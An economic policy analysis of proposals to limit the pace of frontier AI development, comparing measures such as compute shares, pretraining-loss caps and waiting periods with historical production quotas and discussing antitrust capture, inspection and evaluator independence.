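Embedded evaluators are the hardest to classify. By themselves they only produce information, but Amodei considered them key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check compliance with a limit on the pace of AI development, much as production inspectors checked compliance with oil quotas. A company could therefore support them for safety alone, or to catch rivals that broke a later agreement.

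The move from a waiver in September to a law in November also changes whose approval is needed. Ferguson's agency could not block a legal limit by refusing an exemption, but Congress would have to pass the law, and a president who had rejected regulation could veto it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

By early December, OpenAI's position was the closest to Anthropic's. OpenAI had asked for federal rules in its June blueprint and had signed the accord. Its July endorsement had treated pacing as a future need, but an article Mowshowitz published on December 2 went further and described OpenAI as another company that wanted to pace.

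Google DeepMind's support was more general. Hassabis had backed Amodei's September proposals, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the accord, but neither step committed the company to a particular speed limit. Google had also signed the July letter in favor of open-weight models, which are difficult to fit into a pacing scheme because a developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded.

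Microsoft was among the first to ask for licensing in 2023, but it played little part in the events of September 2026. It did not sign the accord or, as a company, the employees' letter, and the subscribers did not sue it. It did sign the open-weights letter, which shows that it wanted to keep such models available but gives little indication of whether it would accept a legal limit on the speed of its own research.

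## Where the AI proposals match the historical pattern, and where they differ

Oil operators and steelmakers turned to compulsory limits after private ones had failed. AI companies, by contrast, have never tried a binding agreement on the speed of development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI developers to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. Lawfare cites the letter as an example of how little an appeal achieves when each company expects the others to continue, but the letter bound nobody, so its failure is weak evidence about how a binding agreement would fare.

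The clearest restraint since then has been unilateral. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic promised in November 2026 to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

The case for state enforcement therefore rests more on theory than on experience. The industry has few leading firms, which should make restraint easier to sustain. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But the winner of this race might never have to share the market again. Suppose that a firm in the four-firm example that breaks the limit has a probability p of driving out its rivals for good, after which it earns the monopoly profit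 of 2,025 in every period. Otherwise competition returns and it earns 324. Restraint pays only if

506/(1 − δ) ≥ 791 + δ × [2,025p + 324(1 − p)]/(1 − δ).

If p is above (506 − 324)/(2,025 − 324) = 10.7 percent, a defector expects to earn more than 506 in every period, so a company will exceed the limit however patient it is. Companies that expect self-improving AI to give its first developer a lasting lead are in this position, which gives them a better argument for outside enforcement than most of the older industries had. The argument is weaker if the companies also believe that winning the race could destroy the winner.

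### What a limit would count

Texas limited oil output by the barrel, and one barrel was worth about as much as another. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no such unit, because an extra point on any existing measure does not always represent the same amount of improvement.

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to count. But a fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as companies find better training methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a company at the cap can get results that would have needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set.

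*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested measuring pretraining loss instead. During pretraining a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki would have developers commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting transformative new capabilities when OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.70 to 0.68. If the measure uses natural logarithms, a model at 0.70 is about as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

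Officials would have little time to act on such a measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. The drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test text, and OpenAI's test text comes from its own code.

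Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica reports Anthropic's objections that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could meanwhile find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly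 but could still be extremely capable. They would accept a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme.

Their organization, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, prefers to limit what companies do with their computers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, published four options in August:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of compute for serving outside customers (perhaps 70 percent) and for safety research whose code and results the company publishes (perhaps 25 percent);
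- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, which outside assessors would estimate.

The minimum shares would leave only 5 percent of compute for everything else, including the development of better models. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to cap capability research at 15 percent of compute, compared with 64 percent in their example of a company today. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. Their cap covers experiments as well as training runs, so it would also slow the discovery of better methods, which a limit on training compute would not do.

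However, capping the share of compute does not cap the amount. Once a company's total compute has grown to 4.3 times its original size, 15 percent of it equals 64 percent of the original total. A company can therefore raise its allowance by buying more chips, as Japanese cotton mills did by buying spindles. The incentive to overbuild is weaker for AI companies because chips outside the capped share can earn money serving customers. Lifland and colleagues would also have the government adjust the shares as it measured capabilities.

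Waiting periods are simple to count in days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's proposal that a company wait 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week pretraining delay adds only two or three days, because other research continues. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty.

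| What officials would limit | How a company could get around it | Older counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Use better training methods | None close |
| Share of compute for capability research | Relabel research as safety or product work, or buy more chips | Quotas by spindle or well |
| Pretraining loss | Do more reinforcement learning | Price floors that left firms free to compete with gifts |
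| Days before a model may assist research | Make many upgrades, each too small to count | Producing days in Texas |
| Estimated risk | Press the assessors for a lower estimate | "Reasonable cost" under NIRA codes |

A limit on risk comes closest to the purpose but is the hardest to apply fairly. A monthly risk of 1 percent adds up to 11 percent over a year, and nobody can check such an estimate by measurement. Lifland and colleagues concede that a risk limit is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Capability limits have a related problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

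Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, groups the options for pacing into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. He would combine all three in sequence. He writes that input limits are the easiest to measure and agree on but also seem easy to game. If no workable method is ready when politicians want one, he expects them to use something blunter, such as shutting down a lab or two.

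### Who would set and divide it

Pachocki's plan resembles an NIRA code in that the companies would write the limits. Kaplan says each company could adopt the plan individually. Individual adoption would reduce the antitrust risk but leave nobody to enforce the limits. Under Amodei's law and the AI Futures Project's plans, the government would make the final decision.

None of these plans would assign each company its own quota, as Texas did for each well. But a uniform rule can still favor some companies. Suppose the leader scores 150 on a capability scale, its closest rival scores 140, and each gains 20 points a year. (This treats all points as equal, which Lewis would dispute.) The rival is six months behind. If the government sets a ceiling of 155, the leader has to stop there, and the rival catches up in nine months. If the government limits both to 10 points a year, the gap stays at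 10 points, but the rival is now a year behind.

A leader that wanted to protect its position would therefore choose a speed limit over a ceiling. A waiting period slows a rival that is catching up if it applies to any model much better than its developer's previous one, but it slows only the leader if it is limited to models much better than anything else on the market.

### Who would inspect, and with what penalty

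Inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch than the 9,300 wells of East Texas. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, each company would log every job on its chips, classify it, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Classification is the weak point because an AI company could book capability research as safety work, much as Texas operators could credit oil from a good well to a dummy well. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore count doubtful work as capability research. They note that counting all work would be simpler still, but companies could not then shift compute to safety.

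METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early outside inspection, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. This may well be true, and publishing the evidence would then defeat the purpose of pacing. But the public has to trust conclusions when the inspected company has withheld much of the evidence for them. A government inspector could examine such evidence in confidence and report on it to other officials without needing the company's permission.

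Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors. Karpf argues that supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. An AI company with voluntary evaluators is in roughly the same position as a shop that displayed the Blue Eagle, because it has little to fear except bad publicity.

Amodei's proposed law would go much further, since the government could block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release. That is probably more effective than a fine, because it prevents a defector from winning, provided that inspectors find out in time. In the example with a permanent winner, if p is 20 percent and δ is 0.9, the expected penalty has to exceed about 1,700 to deter defection, compared with the 285 a defector gains in its first period. A flat charge per tonne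 failed to stop Klöckner from exceeding its steel quota, even though much less was at stake.

### Developers outside the limit

Foreign AI developers can replace some of what American companies hold back, as foreign oil producers did. But they also depend on the American companies they compete with. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic limit would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. In the oil industry, closing wells in Texas did not slow production abroad.

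This may not be enough to preserve the American lead. Suppose American and Chinese models both improve by 20 points a year, and half of the Chinese gain comes from copying. If a limit halves both American progress and the gains from copying, American models improve by 10 points a year and Chinese ones by 15. A 10-point American lead then disappears in two years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

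Models that anyone can download are harder still to control. The AI Daily Brief mentioned talk in the summer of 2026 of a US ban on Chinese open models. Like the oil import quotas of 1959, such a ban would protect American companies from cheap competition. It would not stop anyone in China from training a model or anyone in a third country from running it. A ban on American use would therefore do little to reduce the danger if that danger lies in what self-improving systems might do anywhere.

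OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may already be cooperating against some outsiders. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cites a Bloomberg report that the three were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The antitrust chief declined to discuss the report but said his department monitors the issue.

### Would the limits protect the leaders?

Under most of the older schemes, buyers soon paid higher prices, but a limit on research might not raise prices. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent when the company cuts back on capability research, which should make existing models cheaper to use.

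The companies could still profit by spending less on keeping up with each other. If each firm in the four-firm example spends 200 of its competitive profit of 324 on research, it keeps 124. If a law halves each firm's research spending, each keeps 224 while selling the same product at the same price. Customers lose the improvements the forgone research would have produced, which is the harm the subscribers allege in their lawsuit.

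Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and was not worried enough to delay going public. A speed limit would help Anthropic stay ahead in an industry where, by Baasch's account, one lab's model overtakes another's on some test every week. Amodei acknowledges a tension in leading, which he thinks gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerates the whole field. As the earlier example showed, a ceiling could let rivals catch up, so a leader's support for that kind of ceiling would be better evidence of good faith than its support for a speed limit.

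Parekh notes that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period. This is consistent with investors expecting pacing to be profitable. But the shares had fallen below their initial price a week earlier, and the studies of cotton dust rules show that a single day's price movement can establish little.

Compliance costs could also keep new companies out. If logging, audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and half for one that takes in $40 million. An obvious remedy is to exempt small developers, but the line is hard to draw. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold in training compute would exempt increasingly capable models, while a much lower one could cover companies that pose little danger. An exemption based on a company's total research spending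 would probably work better than one based on a single training run.

Independent experts may be scarce. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, reports that AI companies such as Scale AI set or helped set many of the standards at the British and American government safety institutes. Karpf writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employee at the next desk will eventually apply to join the company, and that an evaluator paid by the company's own funders is hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

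Keeping industry experts out altogether would cause other problems. The Texas Railroad Commission's poorly qualified inspectors were easy to intimidate, and officials who know little about an industry have to rely on what its companies tell them, as the NRA did with steel. A levy on the AI companies could fund high salaries for government evaluators, who would have to wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected. The waiting period would reduce the conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

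Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also discuss how to structure safety talks without one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Nearly all opposed a congressional exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." Another thought the developers' incentives were so poor that the government should regulate AI directly. The experts came from across the political spectrum, but the Chamber chose them, so their answers are not a representative survey.

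The best argument for some legal protection is that companies may avoid even harmless cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources as examples. Guidance could reassure the companies, but the Mercatus Center notes that the federal agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration and did not ask whether to replace them until February 2026. Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would cover only the sharing of information about threats. None of this requires immunity for an agreement on how fast to develop AI, and the government could set that pace by order instead.

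The danger may be real even if the whole capture argument is right. People who never use AI could suffer from a cyberattack or a loss of control. A limit can then be worth having even though it enriches the leader, as in the example with 30 of damage per unit. The leader's gain is a reason to examine who holds the quotas and who pays for the inspectors.

Cartels typically wanted to cut output by more than the public interest required, whereas some of the AI companies' critics want much stricter rules than the companies propose. Lifland considers Amodei's waiting period helpful but too short, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate and that its race for the lead makes others race too. If they are right, the greater risk is capture of the lax kind, in which companies steer the government toward rules that look strict and change little. Both kinds of capture could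 occur together if the rules were light for the leaders and costly for newcomers. But capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense requires a shift in policy, and so far there is no law on pacing to examine.

### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Earlier failure it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials set the limit | Trade associations wrote NIRA codes to suit themselves | Officials know less than the companies and may act too slowly |
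| Auction or tax instead of free quotas | Free quotas raised profits and set off races for wells, mines and spindles | Research may move abroad, and the richest company may buy the most |
| Narrow immunity | European steelmakers kept colluding after their quotas ended | Some useful cooperation remains risky |
| Published records | Violators of NIRA codes kept displaying the Blue Eagle | Competitors learn from them |
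| Expiry date | Governments renewed the steel quotas for almost eight years | Companies can save up improvements for the day it ends |
| Seats for entrants and the public | Industry members ran the code authorities | Members may demand exemptions |

An agency that sets limits independently must also act quickly. If seven weeks separate one level of loss from the next, the agency cannot hold six months of hearings each time, as the NRA did for pencils. It could set a schedule in advance and hold hearings only on changes to that schedule. This would leave it less room to respond to surprises but give companies fewer occasions to lobby.

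Auctioning the right to do capability research would give the public the money that free quotas leave with the companies. But an established company may outbid a newcomer to keep it out. In the earlier example, a monopolist earns 2,025, and each of two competing firms earns 900. If the newcomer needs a permit to enter, the monopolist will pay up to 1,125 for it, while the newcomer will pay at most 900. An auction would therefore need a cap on each company's purchases or a reserve for entrants. A tax on capability research avoids this problem, but officials would have to guess how high to set it. A company that expects a permanent lead might pay almost any tax, so the tax would have to be combined with a fixed limit.

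Published records help the public check promises, and companies have started to provide some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators from several organizations, which would reduce its dependence on METR. Pachocki, however, weighed the risk that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where it stood. Openness also makes collusion easier, as price filing did under the NIRA. A sensible rule would require companies to publish past compute shares and safety incidents but keep prices and release plans confidential.

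Expiry dates work poorly if companies can prepare for them. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay shows how much progress can continue under a narrow limit. A temporary limit on pretraining alone might be followed by a burst of improvements that companies had saved up. The limit therefore has to either cover research too or loosen gradually. Renewal should require new evidence of danger, so that companies cannot keep a comfortable arrangement by default.

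Giving entrants seats on a board would make it harder for the leading companies to write rules against them. But small producers had plenty of influence in Texas, and they used it to win exemptions that grew until marginal wells produced almost three-quarters of the East Texas field's output. AI startups could likewise ask for an exemption broad enough to cover a future frontier developer. Public members would pose less of that risk, though those without their own technical staff would depend on the companies' explanations. A board could let entrants help draft the rules and leave decisions on exemptions to members with no stake in any AI company.
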